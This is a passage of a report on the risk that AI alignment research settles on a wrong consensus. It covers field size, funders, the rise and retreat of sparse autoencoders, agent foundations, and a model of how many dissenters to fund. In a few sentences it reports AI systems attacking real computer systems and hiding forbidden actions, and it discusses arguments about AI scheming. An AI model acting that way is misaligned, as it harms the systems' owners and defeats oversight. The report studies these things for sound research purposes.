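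Papers that shared authors agreed with each other 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for papers that did not. A reader who took agreement as a sign of reliability would therefore have put more trust in the papers that shared authors, even though they were less independent.

This was an observational study, so other differences between the communities could explain part of the result. It also examined who tested a claim and how, not how freely researchers communicated. A community could publish everything and still have independent teams check its claims. Duede and Evans (Evans worked on both studies) think this is hard in practice because scientists need shared methods and training to understand and trust one another's work. They also worry that when researchers share data and code openly, the first method that works well can become the standard and crowd out equally promising ones.

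### Smaller fields without a decisive experiment

Ulcer researchers could count relapses after a year, and computer scientists could enter rival programs in the same contest. These tests let small minorities persuade almost everyone once the results favored them. Alignment researchers can run controlled comparisons on present systems, but they disagree about what the results show about more capable ones. Dissenters could therefore go on arguing about those later systems for just as long whether they were right or wrong. Those who were right could remain in much the same position as Lykoudis, with many apparent successes and no comparison that critics would accept.

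The life sciences also have far more people than alignment research. American medical schools and their associated hospitals had more than 200,000 faculty in 2015, so when a star scientist died, many researchers in neighbouring subfields could move in. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields that organise research differently. Newcomers to alignment could come from machine learning, a large neighbouring field. But deference might do more damage in a small field, because one person can be prominent throughout it.

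Small fields also find it harder to check results independently. Even among the drug and gene claims, 89% appeared in only one paper. A small field has too few researchers to put several teams on every claim, but a separate team could use different methods to check the results that other researchers rely on most. This would catch many experimental errors, though not a mistaken assumption that every team shares. Duede and Evans cite Louis Pasteur's anthrax vaccine, which in one historian's account succeeded on French farms that kept to his laboratory's standards of cleanliness. An alignment method could likewise pass repeated tests because each test reproduces the conditions in which researchers developed the method.

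None of this evidence shows how many dissenters a field needs. About 2.5% of the ulcer papers from the decade before Palmer mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one discussed them in any detail. That was probably too little dissent. Alzheimer's research has had many more dissenters, and researchers in the field still disagree about whether there were enough.

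## The alignment field measured against the models

In the models, a community's risk of settling on the wrong approach depends on its size, who sees whose results, how much its members want to fit in, and how well their results distinguish good approaches from bad ones. Alignment research has rough counts for some of these factors and hardly any measurements of the others.

### How many researchers, and where they work

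A list from September 2025 has 68 active organisations doing technical AI safety research, with about 620 full-time-equivalent staff, about double the estimate for 2022. Staff numbers had been growing by roughly 21% a year, and at that rate would reach nearly 800 by the end of 2026. At least four in ten of those people would have joined within the previous three years.

The list has roughly 280 people at non-profits and training programmes, 165 at companies, 130 at universities and 50 in government. The company figure is probably much too low. It includes only 40 people for Anthropic, while a single Anthropic interpretability paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), has 26 authors. The list also leaves out many Chinese groups, and researchers whose employers don't call their work AI safety.

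Universities seem to matter more than the list implies if the field is defined more loosely. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and AI ethics, and 71% of them worked in academia. They recruited mainly through one conference, so this isn't a reliable estimate of the academic share.

Even the narrow count is far above the dozen or so agents at which sparse networks did best in Jonard and colleagues' simulations. But far fewer people work on any one approach. The list puts about 120 people under interpretability, including everyone it counts at Anthropic, and only eight under agent foundations.

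### Who hears from whom

Many newcomers enter through the same few programmes. The largest is probably MATS, a fellowship that pairs trainees with established researchers. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, each cohort places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors. The field was growing by about 130 people a year in 2025, so if most fellows stay, these mentors strongly influence what the next generation considers good work.

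Some mentors also select applicants by their judgement. In 2026 about 394 of the roughly 600 applicants who reached the third stage for empirical projects took a "research taste" test, in which they evaluated an imaginary research direction. Such a test may pick out people who think like the graders as well as people who think clearly, and the two are hard to tell apart in a field without agreed standards.

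Researchers also share offices, such as Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI, and read the same forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. A striking result can therefore reach most of the technical community within days, as it would in Zollman's complete network.

Links to neighbouring communities are sparser. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers from machine learning and language-processing conferences and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields. Bo and colleagues found that technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than other survey respondents did.

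In Jonard and colleagues' simulations, groups did well once about 10% of their links were redirected at random, so a field in which up to 20% of collaborations cross a boundary may have enough links between groups. But those links depend on few people, and safety and ethics researchers often study different questions. An ethics researcher who never hears of a misleading interpretability result won't be misled by it, but is unlikely to be testing the alternative.

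### Money and computing

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Early in 2025 it invited proposals for $40 million of technical safety research. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, that would pay for 200 researchers for a year, about a third of the number on the 2025 list. AI companies don't publish what they spend on their own safety teams, so outsiders can't tell what share of the field's money comes from any one source.

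The FTX Future Fund, a large funder of the field, began making grants in 2022 and closed suddenly that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed. Governments have since added money. The UK's AI Security Institute and its partners opened a £15 million alignment fund in 2025.

Companies also supply computing and project ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) describes the projects offered to Anthropic's research fellows, which last four months and allow $15,000 of computing a month. Staff at just three organisations, Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote the 93 project proposals collected for the paper.

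Lack of access to models may limit researchers more than lack of money. They can inspect the internals of a leading company's model only if the company lets them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that nobody outside the companies knows whether Goodfire's findings about neurons apply to models with secret architectures. Openly released models reduce this dependence. Cammarata could challenge the majority using Qwen3-32B and Kimi K3, Chinese models that anyone can download.

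As in Holman and Bruner's model of industry funding, a few funders can shape a field just by choosing whom to support. An AI company that wants tools for its next model will tend to hire people who can build them, and fewer people will work on problems that matter only for much later systems.

### Whether the field is a monoculture

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues made the best-known case that the field is too uniform, in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They studied the field's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and argued that these reinforce one another. A newcomer may read about AI risk on a forum, get career advice from people who write there, and win a prize judged by members of the same community. Many of these people also share ideas from effective altruism and the study of existential risk.

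Critics inside the field have similarly argued that if people must accept Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's arguments to be taken seriously, members of the community will probably make the same mistakes. Defenders reply that no one wants to keep explaining why an advanced AI might be hard to unplug, and that biologists don't reargue Lamarck's theory whenever someone new joins their field. They add that many leading researchers, including Stuart Russell and Paul Christiano, accept only parts of what Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote, and that some came to alignment despite disliking the early work.

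Even a small correlation between researchers' errors can make a large group's average opinion much less reliable. If any two researchers' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average opinion of n researchers is only as reliable as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 600 researchers, that is about ten independent researchers if ρ is 0.1 and about 86 if ρ is 0.01. Nobody has measured ρ for alignment, and it surely differs between questions.

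Researchers who read the same books may sincerely agree, so shared opinions aren't the same as conformity. Ahmed and colleagues' study explains how a shared outlook could spread, but it doesn't measure how many researchers privately reject that outlook. The evidence that people hide their disagreement is mostly anecdotal, like the account of Christiano's years at OpenAI.

### How well researchers can judge research

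Anyone who wants to drop the unpromising dissenters has to be able to recognise unpromising research. *TASTE* tested a version of this ability on 135 research proposals, which the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers from MATS and Constellation, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored the proposals for each question, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores.

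Before these discussions, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, researchers from the other pair agreed only 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If two equally skilled judges make independent errors and each picks the better proposal with probability q, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 53% therefore implies that each is right about 62% of the time, and less if they tend to make the same mistakes. A majority of eleven independent judges this good would be right about 80% of the time, so if they were choosing which of two research programmes to close, they would close the better one about once in five decisions.

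Discussion alone didn't help much. Agreement with the other pair was 49% afterwards, though it was 68% where the first researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored with strong confidence and at least two points apart. The ten researchers' scores allowed more than 14,000 comparisons, but only 166 met both conditions. The final test has 92 because the study also limited how often one proposal could appear.

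On these 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would match the labels 77% of the time. A stricter measure, covering only 50 of the pairs, gave 83%. Both figures come from unusually clear cases, so researchers would agree less often about an ordinary pair of proposals.

AI models did worse. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were close to chance. Each model's margin of error is about ten percentage points. Fable 5 got 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. It seems to have favoured whichever proposal answered the question most directly, despite instructions not to. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

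A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* objected that the human judges had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. More time would probably have helped with some disagreements. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know of relevant earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations about how well a technique would generalise or how future AIs would behave, which careful reading won't settle. And 21% came from different views of how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty, which new evidence may not settle.

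The low agreement between researchers from two closely connected institutions is also some evidence against a monoculture. But all the proposals grew out of three areas of mainstream empirical work: keeping untrustworthy AIs under control, building deliberately misaligned models to study, and supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. None proposed work on agent foundations, for example. Researchers might agree much more about which broad approaches are hopeless, and TASTE can't show whether they would be right.

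A funder could still safely reject a proposal that repeats known work or whose experiment can't answer its own question. Otherwise, rankings of alignment research seem too unreliable to justify excluding anyone.

### The rise and partial retreat of sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Interpretability researchers adopted it because individual neurons seemed unreadable. In 2023 Anthropic had people rate the interpretability of a small language model's neurons from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

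The main worry about sparse autoencoders was that they wouldn't work on large models. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues extracted interpretable patterns from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, eight months after Anthropic first used the method on a one-layer network.

*EIS XIII* (2024) immediately objected that Anthropic had not yet shown that the method beat simpler ones at anything an engineer needed. A defender replied in the comments that finding out whether a technique works on larger models is important in itself, and that eye-catching results help draw people into the field.

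In March 2025, Google DeepMind's team published the comparison that critics had wanted. It reported that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activity, and that the team would put less effort into the method. A month later, Dario Amodei still argued for ambitious research, saying that looking inside models might let developers block all "jailbreaks", the tricks that get a model to break its rules, instead of finding each one by trial and error.

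In December 2025, DeepMind's team announced its wider move away from reverse-engineering. Nanda, Engels and colleagues wanted to work directly on problems that matter for safety and to measure progress on tasks with checkable results. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda stressed that these tasks should be testable on current models.

Lindsey announced Anthropic's change of priorities a year later, on 3 December 2026. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. Another is the need to work out why AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

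The retreat is only partial. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* still described sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool. In August, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, pursued the old hope of reading a network like a computer program, though in a single-layer model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried a new approach in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one model to describe another's internal activity in words and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. This helped them find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 had an unstated belief that it was being tested.

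Cammarata has returned to studying individual neurons. He retrained an old image-recognition network with later improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, when almost none had been before. If that is right, the decision to give up on neurons may have been reasonable at the time, but the approach improved while few people were trying it, as neural networks did after 1969. testingthewaters finds the work impressive but points out that interpretability is also supposed to help researchers predict how models will behave in situations unlike their training data. As the essay's title suggests, how easy a network is to interpret depends on which data researchers test it with.

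This history has some features of the bandit model. A striking result reached everyone at once, many researchers moved to the same method, and some later left it after disappointing tests. But the community didn't settle permanently on one method, since at least four approaches to interpretability were active in 2026. Researchers could compare methods on existing AI models, and the first team to announce that it was pulling back from the popular method had run such a comparison itself. The dissenters had asked for this kind of test a year earlier, though there is no evidence that their criticism led to it.

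Unpopular views about interpretability can also attract powerful supporters. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

### Mathematical agent foundations

Researchers in agent foundations have had much less success winning people over. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, led this work for most of its history. Its researchers looked for mathematical accounts of goals, decisions and reasoning under uncertainty. In 2016, for example, they published an algorithm that assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

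Supporters think researchers need this kind of theory because experiments on present systems may reveal little about far more capable ones, and there may be no time to learn from failures. Sceptics reply that the theory describes idealised agents that barely resemble today's language models, and that it is hard to tell whether a definition is right without experiments. As language models improved, empirical researchers could test their ideas on them, and most new people and money went to empirical work.

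MIRI then gave up on most of its research. In January 2024 it announced that it would focus on policy and public communication because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its agent foundations researchers left that year. The 2025 list still has eight people in this area, or 1.3% of the total. Even if the list missed two thirds of the people in this area, their share would be about 4%.

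Theorists don't seem to have been excluded. The leading group stopped because it was pessimistic about the time available, and others, such as Dovetail, have continued. Theorists need little equipment, so they can carry on whatever their colleagues do. The British alignment fund also invited proposals in complexity theory, game theory and other mathematical fields.

A theorist can prove a theorem beyond doubt and still fail to persuade colleagues that it is useful for understanding real AI systems. DeepMind's comparison changed minds about sparse autoencoders within months, but no comparable test exists for a definition of agency.

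### Critics of the classic arguments

Some critics reject the reasons that brought many people into the field. Around 2020 Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, argued that people making the classic arguments for AI risk confused a sudden jump to human-level AI with a sudden jump from there to superintelligence. He thought writers who argued for the second jump while assuming the first had made catastrophe look more likely than it was. Garfinkel went on to direct the Centre for the Governance of AI, one of the field's main policy organisations.

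Another critic, Quintin Pope, won one of the field's largest prizes. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran a contest for essays that might change its views on AI risk. It gave him one of two top awards of $50,000 for arguing that human evolution provides no evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly outgrow its alignment.

In February 2024 Pope and Nora Belrose attacked the "counting argument" for expecting AIs to scheme. According to this argument, training will probably produce a schemer because many different goals could lead an AI to behave well in training in order to gain power later, while only a few goals are the intended ones. Pope and Belrose replied that far more possible networks memorise their training data and fail on new data than succeed on both, so the same reasoning would wrongly imply that neural networks can't generalise. Defenders answered that a proper version of the argument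 weights each possibility by how easily training would find it, and that scheming might still be the more likely outcome.

None of this settled the question. The incidents Lindsey describes count against the most optimistic predictions, but covering up a forbidden action is still far less extreme than seizing power.

In the models' terms, these critics had a trust weight well above zero. The field's members published their essays, argued with them in detail and sometimes paid them. The critics also used the field's vocabulary and addressed its questions. Critics from AI ethics, who object to the focus on hypothetical catastrophes and to the influence of effective altruism, have had a cooler reception. Bo and colleagues cite earlier work in which relations between the two communities range from open confrontation and disengagement to attempts to build bridges. The treatment of three well-received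 critics doesn't show how most critics are treated, since people who gave up after a hostile response are harder to find.

### Votes and moderation on the forums

On LessWrong, users who have received more votes cast votes that count for more. The site collapses comments with very low scores and limits how often people can write if their recent work has been unpopular. Moderators introduced these limits in 2023 to maintain quality as interest in AI brought many newcomers. Together, the site's rules could silence dissenters, because long-standing members have the most influence over who gets seen. LessWrong also lets readers vote separately on whether a comment is good and whether they agree with it, which should help someone who argues well for an unpopular view.

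There doesn't seem to be any good study of whether these rules drive away people who later turn out to be right. The best related evidence comes from a news site where Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, gave randomly chosen new comments a single upvote or downvote. The first reader of a falsely upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it, and its final score was 25% higher on average. Later readers corrected the false downvotes. Early upvotes may therefore raise a score more than early downvotes lower it, but that site didn't weight votes or limit unpopular users.

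### Whether AI agents widen the search

AI agents now do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents work on ten measurable problems, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

Agents like these could make unpopular approaches much easier to test. An agent doesn't need a career or a colleague's approval. In Justin and colleagues' simulations, even a little exploration did much to prevent lock-in. Cammarata recommends running large numbers of automated experiments on neurons and circuits. A modern model has too many neurons for people to examine by hand, so AI may already have helped revive an abandoned approach.

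There are also reasons to expect less variety. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had a model generate 4,000 ideas on each of several topics in language processing, and only about 200 per topic were distinct. Expert reviewers still rated the model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts, so a researcher may find an AI's suggestion original without knowing that hundreds of others have received it. Models have improved since, but Baig and colleagues still varied the papers they showed Claude and filtered its proposals to keep them diverse.

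Measurements across science show a similar pattern. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Researchers who used AI published more and were cited more, but their work covered about a 5% narrower range of topics. Most of the papers that involved AI used older kinds of it to analyse data, so research agents could have a larger or smaller effect.

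AI judges may add to the problem. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of researchers' preferences, the models often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a researcher tended to like. A funder who used such a model to screen proposals would reproduce existing tastes regardless of merit. *SoundnessBench* (2026) found that models were persistently too optimistic when judging whether machine learning proposals were methodologically sound. That bias would exclude fewer dissenters but waste effort on bad ideas.

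Agents will probably widen the search most where researchers can score results automatically. The ten problems that Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues chose all had such scores, and so do many experiments on neurons. Researchers can't yet score whether a method will work on much more capable systems, and agents could draw people away from that question by making it easy to improve whatever can be measured.

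### Where the field falls in the models

The table sets these findings beside the conditions that caused trouble in the simulations.

| Quantity | Where the models show trouble | Estimate for alignment research | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About a dozen agents or fewer; more if beliefs are weak | 600 to 1,000 specialists, but as few as eight on one approach | Fair |
| Independence | Many people relying on the same few sources | Shared training, funders and reading; effective number unknown | Poor |
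| Connectivity | Dense networks with noisy results | Dense among technical researchers, sparse towards AI ethics | Fair |
| Feedback | Approaches that are hard to tell apart | Clear for many present problems, very weak for future systems | Fair for present systems, poor for future ones |
| Conformity | Even mild pressure, if the group is unanimous | Some reports of self-censorship; no measurement | Very poor |
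| Trust in dissenters | Ignoring their results completely | Often substantial for insiders, lower for outsiders | Poor |
| Persistent testing | Nobody testing the disfavoured approach | Several approaches in interpretability; 1 to 4% of people in agent foundations | Fair |

The conclusion depends on how many of the field's views are independent. In the simplest bandit model, the chance of lock-in is at most 1/(N − 1) for N independent views. That ceiling is about 0.2% if all 600 researchers chose their starting beliefs independently, 1.5% if each of the 68 organisations holds a single view, and 11% if there are only ten separate views. Many people in the field are new to it and may hold weak opinions, which could raise the risk, as they did in Jonard and colleagues' simulations. All these figures assume that results are honest evidence about the right question.

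That assumption holds reasonably well when researchers ask which method works best on existing models. The field working on that question is large and has several active approaches, and a good comparison can change its direction within a year or two, so it doesn't seem to be in much danger of lock-in.

The field looks far more exposed to error on the question of what will work for much more capable systems. Present experiments may not bear on the answer, informed people barely agree about which proposals are better, and most researchers have moved to the same broad strategy of working on existing models. They may well be right, but if they are wrong, they might not learn that from their own results, and at most a few dozen people are working on the oldest alternative.

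## How many dissenters to support, and by what means

A few dozen people may be plenty to keep testing an unpopular approach, or far too few, depending on what their work costs and how quickly they could correct a mistake. The models described so far don't show how many people a funder should support. The calculation below gives a number, but it is original to this report and uses invented inputs, so it is mainly useful for showing which facts matter most.

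### A rough calculation

Suppose a community of N researchers has settled on one approach, and m dissenters keep testing a rival. The consensus is wrong and the rival is better with probability q. The community has H rounds before time runs out. Overturning a wrong consensus takes R researcher-rounds of testing, where a researcher-round is one person working for one round. Colleagues give the dissenters' results a trust weight of w. Each researcher-round spent on the worse approach causes a loss of c.

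If the consensus is right, the dissenters spend all H rounds on the worse approach, which costs cmH. If it is wrong, they change the majority's mind after R/(wm) rounds. Until then nearly all N researchers are on the worse approach, which costs about NcR/(wm). The expected cost is therefore

(1 − q)cmH + qNcR/(wm).

More dissenters raise the first term and lower the second. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which happens at

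m = √(qNR / ((1 − q)wH)).

The bandit model gives a value for R. Suppose the majority's credence in the rival is 0.1 and it will switch at 0.5, so the evidence has to multiply the odds by nine. Suppose also that the established approach succeeds 50% of the time and the rival 51%, but the majority suspects the rival's rate is 49%. Each attempt then adds about 0.0008 to the log-odds on average. Since ln 9 is about 2.2, the dissenters need about 2,750 attempts, or 275 researcher-rounds at ten attempts each per round. If the rival succeeds 55% of the time and the majority suspects 45%, about 11 researcher-rounds are enough.

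The table uses the harder problem, with H at 200, w at 1 and q at 0.2, so the funder doubts the consensus a little more than the majority does. Losses are measured in researcher-rounds spent on the worse approach.

| Researchers | Best number of dissenters | Share | Rounds to correct a wrong consensus | Expected cost with them | Expected cost with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20% | 138 | 595 | 400 |
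| 50 | 4 | 8% | 69 | 1,330 | 2,000 |
| 600 | 14 | 2.3% | 20 | 4,600 | 24,000 |
| 1,000 | 19 | 1.9% | 14 | 5,900 | 40,000 |

A community a hundred times larger needs only ten times as many dissenters, because each dissenter protects more people from a shared mistake. A small community therefore needs a larger share of its members to be dissenters.

The last two columns show that a community of ten does worse with its two dissenters than with none, because they take so long to correct a mistake that little time remains to benefit from the correction. At the best value of m the two terms are equal, so the total loss is twice the expected loss from the error while it lasts. With no dissenters, the error lasts for all H rounds. Supporting dissenters is therefore worthwhile only if they would correct a wrong consensus in less than half of those rounds. With these inputs, that requires a community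 of at least 22.

The difficulty of the problem matters even more than the size of the community. On the easier problem, a community of ten needs about a third of one person's time, and a community of 1,000 needs four people. If the approaches differ by only 0.001, as in Zollman's simulations, R rises to about 27,500. A community of 1,000 would then need 185 dissenters, and even they would take too long to justify supporting them.

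### What changes the number

Cutting the trust weight w to a quarter doubles m, because each result persuades people less. In the community of ten, four dissenters would then need 275 rounds to correct a mistake, which is longer than the 200-round horizon. The smallest community in which dissent is worthwhile rises from 22 to 88. Paying people to test an unpopular approach and then largely ignoring their findings is therefore a poor use of money. If colleagues exclude the dissenters completely, w is zero and the community never corrects the mistake.

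If an error does four times as much harm per round as a dissenter's wasted effort, m also doubles, but here the extra dissenters are worth having. Four dissenters among ten would correct a mistake in about 69 rounds, and the expected harm would be lower than with no dissenters.

The chance that the consensus is wrong, q, is the hardest input to estimate, but the square root in the formula reduces the effect of errors in it. For 600 researchers, the best number of dissenters is about 7 if q is 5%, 14 if it is 20% and 29 if it is 50%. Scott Alexander's rough figure of 3.6% for failed theories would give 5 or 6.

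These numbers are for a single rival approach. If a 20% chance of error is divided equally among five rivals, each needs about six people, or 29 in all. That is twice as many as one rival would need, because the calculation assumes that results about one approach provide no information about the others.

A shorter horizon also raises m. With 50 rounds instead of 200, a community of 600 would want 29 dissenters. But if a mistake does its damage at the deadline, for instance because a developer releases a dangerous system then, all that matters is whether the correction arrives in time. The community then needs at least R/(wH) dissenters, whatever its size. That is between one and two people for 200 rounds and between five and six for 50.

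Those would be enough only with average luck, since R is an average. On the harder problem, there is about an 11% chance that the dissenters will need more than twice the average amount of testing. A community that wanted to be nearly 90% sure of a correction within 50 rounds would need 11 dissenters.

### What the formula leaves out

Luck can also make the majority overrate the rival. If the rival is worse, honest tests still have up to a one-in-nine chance of raising the majority's credence in it from 0.1 to 0.5 at some point. But once the majority starts testing the rival, the further results correct that mistake.

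The formula assumes that people change what they work on as soon as they change their minds. Pressure to conform may delay that switch, in which case a wrong consensus would last longer than R/(wm).

A funder also can't assign anyone to an approach that nobody has thought of. In a landscape problem with many peaks, even a rival approach that really is worse may lead to something better. Wu and O'Connor think such problems call for much more exploration than bandit problems do. They add that researchers at the edge of a field rarely know which kind of problem they face.

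For alignment, R is the most doubtful input, because experiments on present systems may not bear on later ones. If they don't, more people doing the same sort of experiment won't help, and the dissenters will first have to find a test that bears on the question. So the figure of 14 dissenters among 600 researchers (roughly the size of the field in 2025) applies at most to questions that experiments can settle.

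The formula can at least be compared with a published simulation. Justin, Šešelja and colleagues found that it was enough for each agent to spend 0.5% of its rounds on its less favoured approach. With their settings for a group of ten and q at 0.2, the formula gives about 2.6%. At 0.5%, the group would still correct a typical mistake before the simulation ended, but only after about 5,500 of the 10,000 rounds. Under the formula, correcting the mistake sooner is worth the extra rounds spent on the less favoured approach.

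### The 25% tipping point

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) reported a much higher figure in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, finding that a committed minority of about a quarter could change what everyone else did. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members of a group met in random pairs, and both partners typed a name for a picture of a face. The partners earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name.

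The experimenters then added people who always used a different name. In the five groups where this minority made up 21% or less, an average of 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where it made up 25% to 31%, at least 72% of the other members adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, increasing the minority by one person made the difference between failure and success.

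The effect is so abrupt because each person who switches makes others more likely to switch. In Centola and colleagues' model, people use whichever name seems most likely to match their partner's, judging by about their last 12 partners. If 15% of a group uses the new name, the chance that at least seven of 12 partners used it is about 0.07%. At 25%, it is about 1.4%, twenty times higher.

This threshold is a poor guide to how many dissenters a research community needs. Neither name was better, and people switched to match their partners. The minority won by repetition, without giving anyone a reason to think the old name was wrong. In the calculation above, by contrast, even one honest dissenter could eventually persuade everyone with evidence. The tipping point in Centola and colleagues' model also stays near 24% in very large populations, which would mean about 150 people in a field of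 600, while the share in the formula shrinks as the community grows.

The experiment is more relevant to a field's customs, such as vocabulary or benchmarks that researchers use because everyone else does. A determined minority might need to make up about a quarter of the field to change those. It could also change them for the worse, since a minority of that size needed only commitment to succeed in the experiment. Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal figure, and earlier estimates for other settings ranged from 10% to 40%.

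### Reserved funds

Wu and O'Connor considered which mechanisms in the models a real community could use, and they think coordination among funders is one of the most promising. Funders would give most of the money to the approaches that look best and smaller amounts to the others. A few laboratories could work permanently on the less promising approaches and report their results to everyone else, so scientists wouldn't all have to divide their time between approaches. If one funder concentrated on a topic, others could fund different ones.

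They reject limiting communication because it can cause delay and polarisation, and because nobody can be sure in advance that a problem is hard enough to justify those risks. Scientists also want to share their work, have many ways to do so, and follow a norm of openness that helps knowledge spread.

They make an exception for teams that work separately for a time and then compare results. Four teams produced images of a black hole this way from the Event Horizon Telescope's data, so that one team's mistake could not influence the others. Working separately makes tests of a single theory independent, but it doesn't keep people working on rival theories.

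Some alignment funders have set aside small sums for particular lines of research. In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, Harms (2026) promised at least $200,000 for research on corrigibility, which means designing an AI that keeps its human supervisors in charge and lets them correct it. Harms thinks almost all AI safety funding goes to other work, such as interpretability and tests of models' behaviour. According to *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1*, more than 100 applicants asked for a total of about $2.5 million, and eight received $132,000 between them.

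Even this fund is unlikely to pay for some unpopular work, including ideas that are incompatible with current machine learning and theory that its manager considers too esoteric to influence real systems. It welcomes arguments against Harms's own account of corrigibility, which should make it less likely to protect one person's version of the idea. Harms doesn't guarantee that the fund will continue after 2026.

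A larger example is the Alignment Project, the fund that the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners opened in 2025. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries and awards in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. The fund had grown to £27 million, some of it from OpenAI, which said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it wanted to support conceptual approaches outside the leading companies.

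The Institute had said that applications for a second round would open in the summer, but the Alignment Project is now unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, according to its website. A researcher who started unpopular work with first-round funding may therefore need another funder just as that work becomes informative.

Reserved funds are tiny compared with the field's main source of money. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026 to technical AI safety, security and training, up from $351 million in 2025. The corrigibility fund's $200,000 is less than one five-thousandth of that. But large funders also pay for less popular work. Coefficient's biggest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that plans to combine experiments with partly automated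 theory.

A reserved pot may also need its own judges. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn finances with other donors, has separate tracks for work that promotes freedom and fairness, judged by people who focus on those values (*S-Process Tracks*, 2026). A funder could similarly let people who understand an unpopular research method decide which versions of it deserve money. Such a pot may also need a size limit. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the freedom track recommended $31 million of grants in 2026, after an estimate of $2 to 4 million, and became the largest track.

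### Lotteries

Reserved funding requires someone to decide which approaches deserve protection. Lotteries avoid some of these decisions. Wu and O'Connor think they suit cases where experts disagree about what is promising and accuracy matters more than speed. A typical scheme rejects weak proposals, perhaps accepts a few outstanding ones, and draws lots for the rest. Wu and O'Connor suggest weighting the draw so that preferred approaches have a better chance but others still have some.

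Ordinary grant review already involves a good deal of chance. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites an Australian study estimating that 59% of funded grants would sometimes have been rejected if the reviewers had been different. It also cites a review of 105 studies concluding that grant review predicts later performance weakly at best, and that its clearest documented effect is a bias against innovative work.

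Several large funders now use lotteries for some grants. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the European Research Council, the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation among those that draw at random from all proposals above a quality threshold. According to the paper, a weakness of this design is that a uniform draw can fund one proposal and reject another that is clearly better.

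The threshold for entering a funding lottery may be a bigger problem for dissenters than the draw, because proposals never enter if the judges think their approach is hopeless. Wu and O'Connor cite a similar concern that initial screening could preserve the funding gap between black and white applicants. Alignment funders could limit the threshold to faults that judges can check, since judges agree on little else.

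A lottery is also a weak way to keep a particular line of work going. Suppose 100 proposals pass the threshold each year, ten of them use an unpopular approach, and the funder draws 20. On average two of the ten will win, but in any year the chance that none will is about 10%. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such year is 63%. The winners will also often be different people from year to year. Persistent testing therefore needs longer grants, though lotteries can help new ideas get a first test.

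### Letting one person decide

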